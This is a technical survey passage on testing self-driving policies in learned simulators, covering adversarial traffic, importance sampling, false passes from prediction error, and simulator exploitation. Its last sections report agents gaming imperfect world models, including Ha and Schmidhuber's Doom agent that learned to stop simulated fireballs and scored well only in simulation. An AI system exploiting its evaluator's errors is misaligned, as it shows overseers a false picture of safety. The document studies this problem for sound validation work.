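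The agent needed between 800,000 and a million simulator steps per scenario. At 0.27 seconds per turn, OmniDreams would take about 60 hours to generate 800,000 turns, so it makes sense to search with boxes first and render only the scenes that look dangerous.

### Steering generated traffic

Testers can also steer a generative traffic model towards dangerous scenarios without training a separate adversary. *Scenario Dreamer* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator in which a diffusion model generates the starting scene, a 64 by 64 metre square with lanes and road users. The model can add more squares as the car drives on, so a route can be longer than any recording. A second model then moves the road users.

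That second model predicts a score for each road user's next two seconds before it chooses an action. The score is lower if the road user collides with the ego vehicle. To make traffic more hostile, Rowe and colleagues use exponential tilting, which changes the probability $p(G)$ of each score $G$ to

$$p_\kappa(G) \propto p(G)\,e^{\kappa G}$$

A negative $\kappa$ makes low scores more probable. Suppose a driver has a 1% chance of colliding, which scores −1, and otherwise scores 0. With $\kappa = -3$, the weight of the collision grows by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20, and its probability rises to 17%. The model draws a score using these adjusted probabilities and then picks an action that fits it, so the driver still behaves somewhat like the drivers in the training data.

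Rowe and colleagues tested a planner that they had trained on 100 scenes from a public Waymo dataset. With traffic tilted towards good behaviour, it collided in 33.8% of drives on 55-metre routes and 52.8% of drives on 100-metre routes. Hostile traffic raised the rate on the longer routes to 59.0%. The risk per metre was about the same on both route lengths. A planner that gets through 55 metres with a probability of 66.2% should get through 100 metres with a probability of $0.662^{100/55}$, or 47.2%, which matches the measured collision rate of 52.8%. Of the 25-point increase from 33.8% to 59.0%, about 19 points came from driving further and about six from making the traffic hostile.

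Some of the generated scenes also begin with vehicles already colliding. Rowe and colleagues measured an initial collision rate of 4.8% among the vehicles that the larger diffusion model placed when they trained it on Waymo's data, and 9.3% when they trained it on nuPlan.

### From failures to a failure rate

A search that makes crashes more common can't simply count them to find out how common they are on the road. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester draws rollouts from an altered traffic model in which danger is frequent, then gives each failure a weight according to how much rarer it would be in ordinary traffic:

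$$\hat P_f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[M(x_i) < 0]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where

- $N$ is the number of rollouts;
- $x_i$ is the $i$-th rollout;
- $\mathbf{1}[M(x_i) < 0]$ is the failure indicator, which is 1 if the minimum margin is negative and 0 otherwise;
- $p(x_i)$ is the probability of that rollout under the model of ordinary traffic;
- $q(x_i)$ is its probability under the altered model.

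For example, suppose another car cuts in sharply in one drive out of 1,000, and the policy crashes in a tenth of those drives and in no others. The true failure rate is one in 10,000, so 1,000 ordinary rollouts would probably contain no crash. The tester instead alters the model so that half of all drives contain a sharp cut-in. 1,000 rollouts then give about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes. Each crash gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the weights add up to about 0.1, and dividing that sum by the 1,000 rollouts gives the true rate of one in 10,000. The relative standard error is about 14%. Plain sampling would need about 526,000 rollouts to reach the same precision.

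The same policy drives under both $p$ and $q$, so its terms cancel in the ratio of a rollout's probabilities under the two distributions. The tester can therefore treat the policy as a black box, even if it is a large neural network.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on a good choice of $q$. If the policy also fails when a child runs out from behind a bus, and the altered model almost never produces that event, the estimate will usually miss it and be too low. When the event does occur, its weight will be enormous and the estimate will jump. The ideal $q$ would produce only failures, in proportion to their real probability, but the tester would need to know the failure rate already to construct it.

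O'Kelly and colleagues approach the ideal in steps, using the cross-entropy method. They run a batch of simulations, pick out the most dangerous ones (usually the worst 1% to 20%, judged by the shortest time to collision), shift $q$ towards them, and repeat. They learned their model of ordinary traffic from videos of American highways, and used it to test a driving policy that works directly from camera images. Their method produced dangerous events 2 to 20 times as often as plain sampling. It also ranks the failures by their probability in ordinary traffic, so engineers know which to fix first. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha later applied this kind of sampling to OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driving system, in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019).

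Feng, Sun and colleagues claimed far larger reductions in testing in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They used reinforcement learning to train the cars around the ego vehicle. This method works poorly when nearly every moment of driving has no bearing on whether there is a crash, so they removed the uneventful stretches from the training data and kept the moments that called for a reaction. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre, gives the example of another driver running a red light. Feng and colleagues also tested a real car running the Autoware driving system on highway and urban test tracks, with simulated cars around it.

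They report that their method makes evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. If that applied to fatal crashes, the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. The speedup isn't directly comparable with the 2 to 20 times that O'Kelly and colleagues report, because importance sampling saves more testing when failures are rarer. A faster test also doesn't make the simulated traffic more realistic.

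### When the traffic model has the wrong probabilities

In the cut-in example, if real drivers cut in sharply once in 200 drives rather than the model's once in 1,000, the true failure rate is one in 2,000. The tester's formula still gives one in 10,000 because it uses the model's figure for $p$, so the car will crash five times as often as the company expects. Running a million rollouts would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

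O'Kelly and colleagues say that the failure probability is meaningful only if the distribution of real traffic can be estimated. They also acknowledge that their highway videos don't show how people behave around an automated car.

The model has the least data on the rare manoeuvres that matter most for safety. If the recordings contain ten sharp cut-ins, their estimated frequency has a sampling error of roughly 32%. If they contain none, the model has to extrapolate. Errors can also build up over a rollout. If a model predicts ten times per simulated second and overestimates the probability of each step of an eight-second dangerous manoeuvre by 5%, the error compounds over 80 predictions, and the model overestimates the probability of the whole manoeuvre by a factor of about 50. Only better data about real traffic can correct these errors, which is one reason to combine simulated tests with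 real ones.

For some learned models, $p/q$ is hard to calculate. A next-token traffic model computes the probability of each movement as it generates it, so the weights take little extra work. A diffusion model generates a movement without computing its probability, and steering the model towards danger makes that probability even harder to calculate. Testers can use a guided diffusion model to find failures, but they can't easily estimate a failure rate from its output.

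### Variants of recorded scenes

*World Engine* (2026) describes a system that generates variations of the dangerous scenes in a set of recordings. Its developers first run a trained policy through each recorded scene in a simulator that takes little compute, because it represents objects as boxes and replays the recorded traffic. They flag the scenes in which the policy would have hit something or left the road, and found 5,340 of them in about half of a set of 103,288 scenes. They then rebuild the flagged scenes with Gaussian splatting and use a guided diffusion model to vary the traffic, so that a car that stayed in its lane in the recording might cut in. A single scene can yield hundreds of variants.

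They use the variants mainly for training. On 288 difficult four-second scenes from separate recordings, the original policy avoided both collisions and leaving the road 73.7% of the time. After training on the variants, it did so 88.9% of the time. A policy they trained on replayed scenes, without letting it interact with them, reached 87.2% but made the least progress along its route of any policy compared. Hesitation may have accounted for part of its score, since a car that hardly moves will meet most safety constraints.

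The developers also tried the method on Huawei's driving system, which had already learned from more than 80,000 hours of driving. In Huawei's simulator, collisions fell by 45.5% across 643 tests in which other cars cut in, and collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 15.8% across 1,206 tests.

The developers chose the 288 scenes because policies tend to fail in them, so neither the 88.9% nor the 45.5% is a rate for real driving. To estimate a failure rate on real roads, they would also need to know how often each scene occurs there and how likely each variant is.

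*Gen-NCAP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of dangerous situations instead of a policy's failures. It models its tests on those of Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe. A tester describes a situation in words, such as a white car driving towards the ego vehicle. One set of models turns the description into a three-dimensional object, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, sets the object's size and path. The simulator inserts the object into a reconstruction of a recorded street, and a video model cleans up the resulting images. Li and colleagues produced 300 scenarios of eight types this way.

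Four published driving models crashed in between 85.0% and 87.6% of the test scenarios. DiffusionDrive had the lowest collision rate, but VAD did best on a score that also accounts for impact speed and what the car hit. DiffusionDrive crashed in every scenario of one type, which could mean that it has a serious weakness or that some of the crashes were unavoidable, as in early adaptive stress testing. Either way, the 85% is a collision rate on hard scenarios. GPT-4o chose the paths to fit a description, without any estimate of how often people drive that way.

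### What a library of scenarios leaves out

Scenario coverage is the share of relevant situations that a set of tests includes. It is easy to define for a few conditions, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten factors, such as weather, road type and the behaviour of the nearest car, with five values each, give almost 9.8 million combinations. Covering every pair of values takes far fewer tests, because there are only 1,125 pairs. However, a set of tests that covers every pair may still have none that combines low sun, a wet road and a cyclist overtaking on the inside.

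Libraries built from recordings have a more basic gap, since they depend on what was recorded. *World Engine* acknowledges that it can find only types of failure that already occur in the logs. It also chooses scenes where one particular policy fails, so a later policy with different weaknesses may pass the resulting tests. Li and colleagues use text prompts to add objects that nobody recorded, but all 300 of their scenarios take place in 47 recorded clips.

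Another difficulty with generated tests is that testers may not get the scene they asked for. In *WM-Cov*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the conditions that the tester requested, those that the simulator produced, and those with at least one valid result. If someone asks for a pedestrian crossing the road on a rainy night and gets a daytime scene with only cars, the test shouldn't count towards rainy nights. They made 360 requests to DriveArena, a simulator with generated camera images, and 304 ran to completion. These included 174 of the 180 five-second tests, but only 130 of the 180 tests that were meant to last 7.5 seconds.

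Artefacts can make coverage look better than it is. Cui and colleagues examined 1,219 dangerous-looking events from TeraSim, a traffic simulator designed to uncover unsafe situations. They classed 230 as valid failures of the driving software, 299 as valid dangerous events without a confirmed failure, and 690 as artefacts, such as a car making an emergency stop because of a gap in the map. When they selected 100 events purely for variety, 17 were valid failures and 58 were artefacts.

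Their own selection rule found 99 valid failures and no artefacts, with almost as much variety. This result is less impressive because the rule penalises events they had already labelled as artefacts. The labels also depend partly on judgement. When Cui and colleagues checked 141 of them, the labels agreed exactly in only 41% of cases. However, most of the disagreements were about which failures were duplicates, and none were about which events were artefacts.

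They also propose that testing can stop once recent runs add little valid coverage and few new types of failure, the uncertainty about the failure rate is small, artefacts are rare, and no required condition is missing. On one set of test events, a simplified version of this rule ended testing after 66 runs. But a type of failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs has about a 94% chance of not appearing in 66 random ones, and a type that the simulator can't produce will never appear.

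## How can prediction error hide a constraint violation?

Suppose the ego vehicle is following another car at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 24 metres behind it. The front car brakes at 8 m/s², but the world model predicts only 6 m/s². The ego vehicle reacts after one second and then brakes at 6 m/s². The constraint is that the cars must not touch.

A car that brakes at a steady rate $a$ from speed $v$ travels $v^2/2a$ before it stops. The ego vehicle covers 20 metres before it reacts and 33.3 metres while it brakes, or 53.3 metres in total. The simulated front car also takes 33.3 metres to stop, so the ego vehicle needs a starting gap of 20 metres. The starting gap is 24 metres, so the test returns a pass. But the real front car stops in 25 metres, which raises the necessary gap to 28.3 metres, and the ego vehicle hits the front car at about 26 km/h.

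The prediction is close at first. Half a second after the front car starts braking, its simulated position is 25 centimetres ahead of its real one, and after one second it is one metre ahead. By the time both the simulated and real cars have stopped, the difference is 8.3 metres. The same braking error moves the stopping point by 2.1 metres if the car starts braking at 10 m/s, and by 18.8 metres at 30 m/s.

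### Which errors change the verdict

The simulated margin is the true margin plus an error:

$$M_{\text{sim}} = M_{\text{road}} + E$$

In the example, the ego vehicle was 4.3 metres short, so $M_{\text{road}}$ is −4.3 metres. $E$ is +8.3 metres, which makes $M_{\text{sim}}$ +4 metres. A false pass occurs when $M_{\text{road}} < 0$ and $E \ge -M_{\text{road}}$, so the error has to be at least as large as the violation it hides.

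The same braking error causes a false pass only if the cars start between 20 and 28.3 metres apart. In that range, the test passes in the simulator but fails on the road. At shorter gaps it fails in both, and at longer gaps it passes in both, even though the simulated margin is 8.3 metres too large in every case.

A simulator's average error is a poor measure of how reliably it detects constraint violations. A simulator might predict the safety margin exactly in 990 of 1,000 test drives, where the car has plenty of room, and overestimate it by 8.3 metres in the ten that are close. Its average error would be about 8 centimetres, yet it could miss a violation in all ten close drives. A second simulator that is off by a metre in every drive would have an average error twelve times as large, but it could give a wrong result only when the true margin is within a metre of zero.

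The direction of the prediction error also matters. Suppose a car violates a constraint by one metre, and the world model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a metre. If the errors average zero, they hide the violation in 2.3% of runs, so repeating the test will reveal it. If the model instead overestimates the safety margin by two metres on average, the violation is hidden in 97.7% of runs, and repeating the test mostly produces more false passes.

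Random errors from one moment to the next are more likely to cause false alarms than false passes. The test keeps the lowest margin of the whole drive, and the lowest of many noisy values is usually below the true minimum. False passes come mainly from errors that persist in one direction, such as when the model predicts that the car in front brakes too gently all the way to a standstill.

### How small errors add up over a rollout

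A simulated violation rate can differ from the real rate by at most the total variation distance between the model's probability distribution and the real one. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. If the model gives hard braking a probability of 1% and the real figure is 3%, the distance is at least 0.02.

Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened so far, the model's distribution for the next observation is within a distance $e$ of the real one. We can then pair simulated drives with real drives so that, if the two have been identical up to now, the next step is also identical with a probability of at least $1-e$. Over $H$ steps, the two drives remain identical with a probability of at least $(1-e)^H$. Identical drives get the same verdict, so the violation rates can differ only because of the remaining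 pairs:

$$\big|P_{\text{sim}}(\text{violation}) - P_{\text{road}}(\text{violation})\big| \;\le\; 1-(1-e)^H \;\le\; He$$

With a per-step error of $e = 0.001$ and $H = 100$ steps, which is ten seconds at ten steps per second, the limit is 0.1. Even though the model is very accurate at each step, if it predicts a violation rate of one in 10,000, the real rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10%. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would require an $e$ of one in ten million. To check that, engineers would need tens of millions of recorded steps for each kind of situation.

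This limit is a worst case. The real violation rate would come close to it if, at every step, the car in front had a 0.1% chance of braking so hard that a crash was inevitable, and the model never generated such braking. The violation rate would then be 9.5% on the road and zero in the simulator. Usually, much of a model's error concerns things that don't affect safety, such as the colour of a parked car, and some errors cancel out.

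Total variation can also be too strict, since it ignores how far apart two outcomes are. A model that puts every car one millimetre too far to the left could have the maximum distance from reality, 1, and the formula would then put no limit on the violation rate.

To apply the formula, engineers need to know that the error is small in the situations the policy under test encounters. These may be quite different from the situations in the training data.

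### Actions that the recorded drivers rarely took

A world model learns from drives in which drivers other than the policy being tested chose the actions. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) point out that the model's predictions are reliable only for combinations of situation and action that those drivers tried. If the policy acts differently, the model has to extrapolate. They call the missing data the action-coverage gap.

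Let $b(a)$ be the probability that the recorded drivers take action $a$ in some situation, $\pi(a)$ the probability that the policy takes it, and $\text{err}(a)$ the model's error for that action. The average error when the policy is driving is

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\text{err}(a) \;=\; \sum_a b(a)\;\frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)}\;\text{err}(a)$$

If a policy takes an action more often than the recorded drivers did, the model's errors on that action become more frequent by the same factor. Suppose the recorded drivers brake late in 0.1% of their approaches to a crossing, and the model predicts the wrong outcome for half of those and the right one for all others. It is then wrong in only 0.05% of the recorded approaches, so it appears very accurate. But if a policy brakes late in 10% of its approaches, the model will be wrong in 5% of them, a hundred times as often. If the recorded drivers never braked late,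 engineers can't use the recordings to estimate the model's error on late braking.

Gaps in the training data can bias a world model's predictions towards a pass when the missing data are mostly unsafe outcomes. This is the case with human driving, which nearly always ends safely. Yang, Chitta and colleagues found in *ReSim* (NeurIPS 2025) that world models trained only on careful driving tend to generate futures that are safe but wrong. For example, when they commanded Vista, an earlier video model, to steer off the road, the generated video didn't follow the command.

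To remedy this, they added bad driving from CARLA, the hand-built simulator. They collected 88,000 clips there, each 4.9 seconds long. A competent policy drove in some of them, and in the others a program picked steering angles and speeds at random, which caused the kinds of mishap that real recordings lack. The CARLA clips made up only about 2% of the training set. The rest was 4 million clips of web video and 85,000 clips from NAVSIM, a public driving benchmark.

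Yang and colleagues then trained the model with and without the CARLA clips, and measured how far the motion in its generated videos strayed from the path it was given. They used 540 scenes from Waymo's public data, which was not used in training. The error was 1.18 without the CARLA clips and 0.86 with them, compared with 1.89 for Vista. Real videos of the same drives scored 0.58, because the measuring method isn't perfect. If we subtract that from both of the model's scores, adding the clips removed about half of its own error. This test covered only ordinary human paths. For dangerous paths, they asked people which videos looked more realistic and followed the path better, and people preferred ReSim's by a large margin.

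Another ReSim experiment comes closer to a safety verdict. It used 300 difficult scenes in which one of two driving policies fails and the other succeeds. ReSim generated a video of what would happen under each policy's plan, a second network scored the videos, and the plan with the higher score was used. On NAVSIM's scale from 0 to 100, which combines collisions, leaving the road, time to collision and progress, the two policies scored 47.7 and 47.2 on their own. Choosing between them with ReSim scored 74.1, or 69.7 when ReSim was trained without the CARLA clips, and perfect choices would have scored 94.2. The full model closed 57% of the gap between random and perfect choice, compared with 48% for the version trained only on careful driving.

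The extra clips clearly helped, but given one good plan and one that fails, ReSim still often picked the one that fails. The scoring network may have caused some of those mistakes. The clips are also limited because CARLA's engineers programmed how its cars skid and collide, and because random steering produces crude mistakes. A well-developed driving policy is more likely to fail by misjudging a gap by half a metre.

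### Drift, missing objects and averaged futures

Even for familiar actions, errors grow as a rollout gets longer, because the model bases each prediction on its earlier ones. Bergamini, Ye and colleagues (2021) measured this growth in *SimNet*, an early learned traffic simulator from Lyft's self-driving division. They started it from 960 recorded scenes, moved the ego vehicle along its recorded path, and compared the simulated positions of the other road users with the real ones. The average difference was 0.76 metres after one second and 2.99 metres after five. Training on 100 hours of driving instead of ten cut the five-second error from 4.28 to 3.19 metres, but training on 1,000 hours cut it by only another 6%.

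Some of this difference isn't error, since a real driver might have acted differently in the same situation on another day. But in the braking example, the front car was only one metre out of place after the first second, not much more than SimNet's average.

Drift can cause false alarms, for instance when a simulated car wanders across the lane marking into the ego vehicle, but in generated video it can also remove the danger. Yang and colleagues found that over 30-second rollouts, Vista's videos became oversaturated and lost the content of the scene. If the cars are no longer recognisable, a policy that works from camera images has nothing to brake for, and a program that measures distances in those images finds nothing close by. Much shorter rollouts can be unreliable too. Oefinger and colleagues found that Vista stayed within 1.8 metres of the commanded path for an average of only 1.6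 seconds, and Epona for 3.2 seconds. A longer test gives the policy more chances to break a constraint, but the test becomes steadily less trustworthy as it goes on.

Individual objects can also vanish from the generated images. The distance margin depends only on the nearest object, so removing an object can raise the margin but never lower it. If a program measures the margin from the generated images, a vanished cyclist can cause a false pass but not a false alarm, unless the policy reacts to the sudden disappearance by doing something dangerous. An invented cyclist has the opposite effect. If the simulator keeps a separate record of where every object is, as AlpaSim does, a cyclist missing from the images still counts toward the margin.

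Ordinary diffusion training does little to teach a video model how objects persist and move. When a clip contains only a little noise, the model can remove it by averaging neighbouring frames, without learning anything about motion. Yang and colleagues therefore raised the share of training steps with a lot of noise from half to two thirds. They also penalised errors in how the scene changes between frames. In the examples they compared by eye, both changes made the generated scenes more consistent, but they do not report how often objects still disappear.

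Averaging can hide a violation even when every object is present. Suppose that in some situation half of all drivers brake at 4 m/s² and half at 8 m/s². A model trained to output the single number with the smallest squared error will learn to predict 6 m/s², although no driver brakes at that rate. This is the prediction from the opening example, so every simulated drive with a gap of 24 metres passes. On the road, the ego vehicle would collide in half of such drives.

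SimNet's network outputs a single steering angle and speed for each road user at each step, so it can't represent such a choice. Next-token and diffusion models avoid the problem by drawing one possible future at random, but they may draw rare futures too seldom. *LitSim* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a severe form of this, in which models trained to fool a critic network can collapse into a few typical behaviours and lose much of the variety in the recordings. For a safety test, losing the 1% of drivers who brake hardest is worse than a slight error in how the other 99% brake.

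### When the simulated car isn't the real car

Errors about the ego vehicle can also hide a violation. In the braking example, suppose the model had correctly predicted that the front car would brake at 6 m/s². The pass would still be false if the ego vehicle's brakes could decelerate it at only 5.3 m/s², or if they took a quarter of a second longer to respond than the simulator assumed. A simulator that assumes new tyres and a dry road will overestimate braking performance for much of a real car's life.

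Changing the controller that follows the planned path can cause similar errors. *Plans Are Not Executions* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies planners that use a world model to compare 256 possible paths before choosing one. The world model has learned how one controller turns planned paths into motion. If the car gets a controller that steers late or accelerates harder, the model will predict the consequences of motion that never happens.

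They tested this entirely in the NAVSIM simulation, with ten controllers that hadn't appeared in training. A planner called WoTE scored 87.98 on average. Adjusting the world model's predictions to suit each controller raised the score only to 88.59, so the adjustment hardly mattered in most scenes. In the scenes where the original planner had scored below 80, it raised the score from 32.0 to 46.1. Part of that increase comes from selecting scenes where the planner did badly, since almost any change to the planner is likely to help there. An adjustment that used no information about the controller also raised the score, to 35.2. But most of the 14-point increase seems to come from knowing how the car would actually move.

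Zhao and colleagues also tried the obvious repair, replacing each planned path with the path that the car would really drive, but it worked less well and barely improved the planner's ranking of the options. The model had learned from planned paths, so it treated the executed path as another plan and predicted how a controller would distort it. Correcting the ego vehicle's motion in such a simulator may therefore require retraining part of the model.

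### Traffic that gives way too easily

Some simulators make other drivers yield by design. LitSim replays recorded traffic until it predicts that another car will come into conflict with the ego vehicle. A learned driver model then takes over that car, brakes or otherwise adjusts its speed, and returns it to the recording after the conflict. Training rewarded this model for behaving like real drivers and penalised it for collisions. Xin and colleagues built LitSim to remove the false collisions that occur in log replay, and it suits that purpose. But if the policy being tested cuts in dangerously close, the predicted conflict triggers an intervention that prevents the collision.

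Suppose a policy cuts in like this once in 100 trips, and 2% of real drivers don't react in time, perhaps because they are looking at a phone. The policy will cause a crash about once in 5,000 real trips, but never in a simulator where every driver reacts. Xin and colleagues similarly object that SafetyNet, an earlier system that filters out simulated movements that lead to collisions, may also remove collisions that nobody could have avoided in reality.

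Common measures of how well traffic reacts can encourage simulated traffic that is too careful. Bergamini and colleagues placed a stationary car in front of a moving one and counted the scenes in which the moving car didn't hit it. A simulator in which cars never hit anything would get a perfect score on this test. In their simulator, SimNet, the moving car avoided a collision in 97% of scenes, which is worse than real drivers would do, so SimNet's traffic is not too careful by this measure.

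Bergamini and colleagues then used SimNet to test a planner based on ChauffeurNet, which learns to drive by imitating people. They ran it once with log replay and once with SimNet's reactive traffic, and counted the errors:

| Type of error | Log replay | SimNet |
|---|---|---|
| Collision at the front | 2 | 2 |
| Collision at the side | 4 | 9 |
| Collision at the rear | 60 | 2 |
| Passiveness (failing to move when it should) | 32 | 124 |

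Many of the 60 rear collisions were false alarms, in which the planner drove slightly slower than the original driver had and the replayed car behind ran into it. In others, the planner made a real mistake by staying stopped at a green light. Both kinds disappeared in SimNet because the car behind now stopped. For the real mistakes, the test recorded passiveness instead of a collision, which describes the planner's fault more accurately but leaves out the risk that a real driver would run into a car standing still at a green light.

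Passiveness errors rose by 92, more than all 60 rear collisions could explain. Bergamini and colleagues looked at the scenes and found that the planner wouldn't set off at a junction if the cars around it were standing still. It had learned to treat a slight movement of the car behind as its cue to go. In log replay, that car moves off when it did in the recording, so the cue is always present and the planner appears to work. Log replay had therefore been giving false passes, which could be detected only when the other traffic waited for the ego vehicle.

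SimNet also learned by imitation, and Bergamini and colleagues confirmed that its simulated drivers have the same defect. This makes the figure of 124 hard to interpret. In some of those scenes, every car may have been waiting for another to move first, while real drivers would have set off and prompted the planner to move. A simulator and a planner that learn from similar data in similar ways can make the same mistake, and testing the planner in the simulator may then exaggerate or conceal it.

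### The same planners in different traffic

More recent experiments have repeated this comparison with many planners on nuPlan, a dataset of recorded drives that comes with software for closed-loop tests. As *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes, testers can replay the recorded traffic or let rule-based drivers react. These drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which keeps each car in the middle of its lane and adjusts its speed to the car ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements in both cases, because they are often uncooperative and so hard to model.

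In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) argue that such simple, passive traffic can hide a planner's faults. A rule-based driver doesn't react to a car in the next lane, so the test can't show how a planner copes when other drivers speed up to close a gap or slow down to open one.

*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven planners in 30 lane-change scenarios, with rule-based traffic and with traffic controlled by SMART, a learned model. Each planner was scored from 0 to 100 for safety, progress and comfort. Nine scored lower with the learned traffic, and two scored higher. DTPP fell from 67.9 to 45.9, while the rule-based PDM-Closed fell only from 61.6 to 54.1 and so ranked above it. PDM-Closed can't change lanes at all, which suggests that the score gives a planner a lot of credit for staying safely in its lane.

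If SMART behaves more like real drivers, the rule-based traffic had been hiding weaknesses in most of these planners. But crude traffic can also be too harsh a test. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran one planner among different kinds of simulated traffic for eight seconds at a time. The rate of collisions with the ego vehicle was 2.33% with rule-based drivers and 1.45% with their own learned drivers. They attribute the difference to the rule-based drivers reacting too late to anything other than the car directly ahead.

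Learned traffic models also produce different results from each other. The table shows the scores of PDM-Closed and PlanTF, a planner trained by imitation, on nuPlan's set of hard scenes. The first three rows are from Distelzweig and colleagues, and the last is from Peng and colleagues.

| Traffic | PDM-Closed | PlanTF |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| Rule-based drivers | 75.2 | 61.6 |
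| Learned drivers (SMART) | 74.0 | 57.5 |
| Learned drivers (nuPlan-R) | 67.3 | 73.4 |

PlanTF does better than PDM-Closed in log replay and nuPlan-R, and worse in the other two. The two teams' set-ups seem comparable, since Peng and colleagues got almost the same scores with rule-based drivers (75.2 and 60.3). The comparison is somewhat unfair to PDM-Closed, because the hard scenes are those where it had done worst, but this bias affects every row.

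A likely reason for the disagreement is how much of the traffic reacts. In nuPlan-R, only the cars that interact most with the ego vehicle use the learned model, and the rest replay their recorded movements. Having this much replayed traffic suits planners trained by imitation. *CaRL* (2025) found that such planners do reasonably well in replayed traffic, which resembles their training data, but have difficulty when rule-based drivers react to them. Peng and colleagues' explanation is instead that realistic traffic brings out the strengths of learned planners. The scores don't show which explanation is right, because nobody has driven these planners through the same scenes on a real road.

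## How can a planner exploit errors in the simulator?

Suppose a planner compares 100 paths past a parked van and picks the one with the largest predicted clearance. All 100 paths would leave the same clearance, but each of the world model's predictions has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The planner therefore picks the path whose clearance the model overestimates most, by about 1.25 metres on average. With 1,000 paths, the average overestimate rises to about 1.6 metres.

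For $N$ independent, normally distributed errors $e_i$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of the largest has the upper limit

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i e_i\big] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

The limit for 100 paths is 1.52 metres, a little above the exact value. The number of paths matters less than the size of the errors. Comparing a million paths would raise the average to only 2.4 metres, but doubling $\sigma$ would double the average.

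Choosing among many paths makes a false pass more likely. When a single path breaks a constraint by one metre, errors of this size hide the violation in 2.3% of cases. If all 100 paths break it by one metre, the chance that at least one looks safe is $1 - 0.977^{100}$, or about 90%, and the planner will choose that path.

Paths differ in their true clearance, so choosing between them still helps. If the true clearances also vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the chosen path's predicted clearance is 1.77 metres above the average, while its true clearance is 0.89 metres above the average. The predicted clearance is therefore still 0.89 metres too high.

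A planner also tends to pick paths that the model predicts less accurately. Suppose 90 of the 100 paths are familiar, with errors of about 0.1 metres, and ten are unusual, with errors of about one metre. If all the paths have the same true clearance, one of the ten unusual paths will appear to have the most clearance more than 99% of the time. The action-coverage gap therefore becomes more dangerous when a planner optimises against the model.

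Model exploitation is an improvement in simulated score that comes from the simulator's errors rather than from better driving. It requires no intent or cleverness, because a planner can exploit errors just by picking the option with the best predicted score from among many.

### Where the selection happens

Some planners search inside their own world model while the car is driving. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes Drive-WM, which generates camera videos of several possible futures and uses them to choose a safer trajectory. A test simulator that is independent of the planner's model can expose a bad choice, but if the same model also runs the test, it will repeat the prediction that led to that choice.

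A developer may also train a policy in the same simulator that is later used to test it. Training can involve millions of small adjustments, each kept because it raised the simulated score, so it searches for simulator errors far more thoroughly than comparing 100 paths does. Anything the policy learned from those errors still affects how it drives in the test.

Developers can cause the same problem without an optimisation algorithm, by releasing whichever software version scores best. Suppose 20 versions all fail 5% of a set of scenarios, and the simulator's errors shift each measured failure rate up or down, typically by about half a percentage point. The best-scoring version will appear to fail only about 4.1%. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between ranking policies in a learned simulator, which may be useful, and optimising them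 there, which is unsafe if the policy can exploit the simulator. These differ only in degree, because a developer who ranks enough versions and picks the best is also optimising.

### The agent that stopped the fireballs

The best-known example comes from *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a task based on the video game Doom. The player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a world model on recordings of random play, trained an agent entirely inside that model, and then put the agent into the real game.

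In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, the agent learned to move in a way that kept the simulated monsters from firing during some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could extinguish it by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. The agent's controller also received the world model's internal state as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

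Their remedy was to make the model less predictable. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into each prediction, and at a low temperature the model nearly always produces its most likely future. They trained agents at five temperatures:

| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
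| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

The agent with the best simulated score did worst in the real game, slightly worse than random play. Raising the temperature, which makes the simulator more random, made exploiting its errors unreliable, so the agent had to learn to dodge. But too much randomness also lowered real scores. The best temperature, 1.15, can't be identified from the simulated scores, because they fall steadily as the temperature rises. Ha and Schmidhuber could find it by testing agents in the real game, where dying does no harm, but a car developer would need road tests.

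*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as this kind of reversal. A simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, $A$ and $B$, for which

$$J_{\text{sim}}(A) > J_{\text{sim}}(B) \quad\text{but}\quad J_{\text{road}}(B) > J_{\text{road}}(A)$$

where $J$ is a policy's expected score. The paper proves that if the set of policies is large enough, for instance if it includes every small variation of some policy, any simulator contains such a pair unless it ranks all of them exactly as reality does or one of the two scores is the same for every policy. A developer choosing among 20 versions has a much smaller set, so there may be no reversal, but the paper finds no general condition that rules one out.

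The theorem covers reversals of any size, including those between two policies that are almost equally safe, so it doesn't imply that every learned simulator is dangerously wrong. The paper also gives a looser definition of exploitation that allows a tolerance, and derives a rollout length within which exploitation under that definition can't occur.

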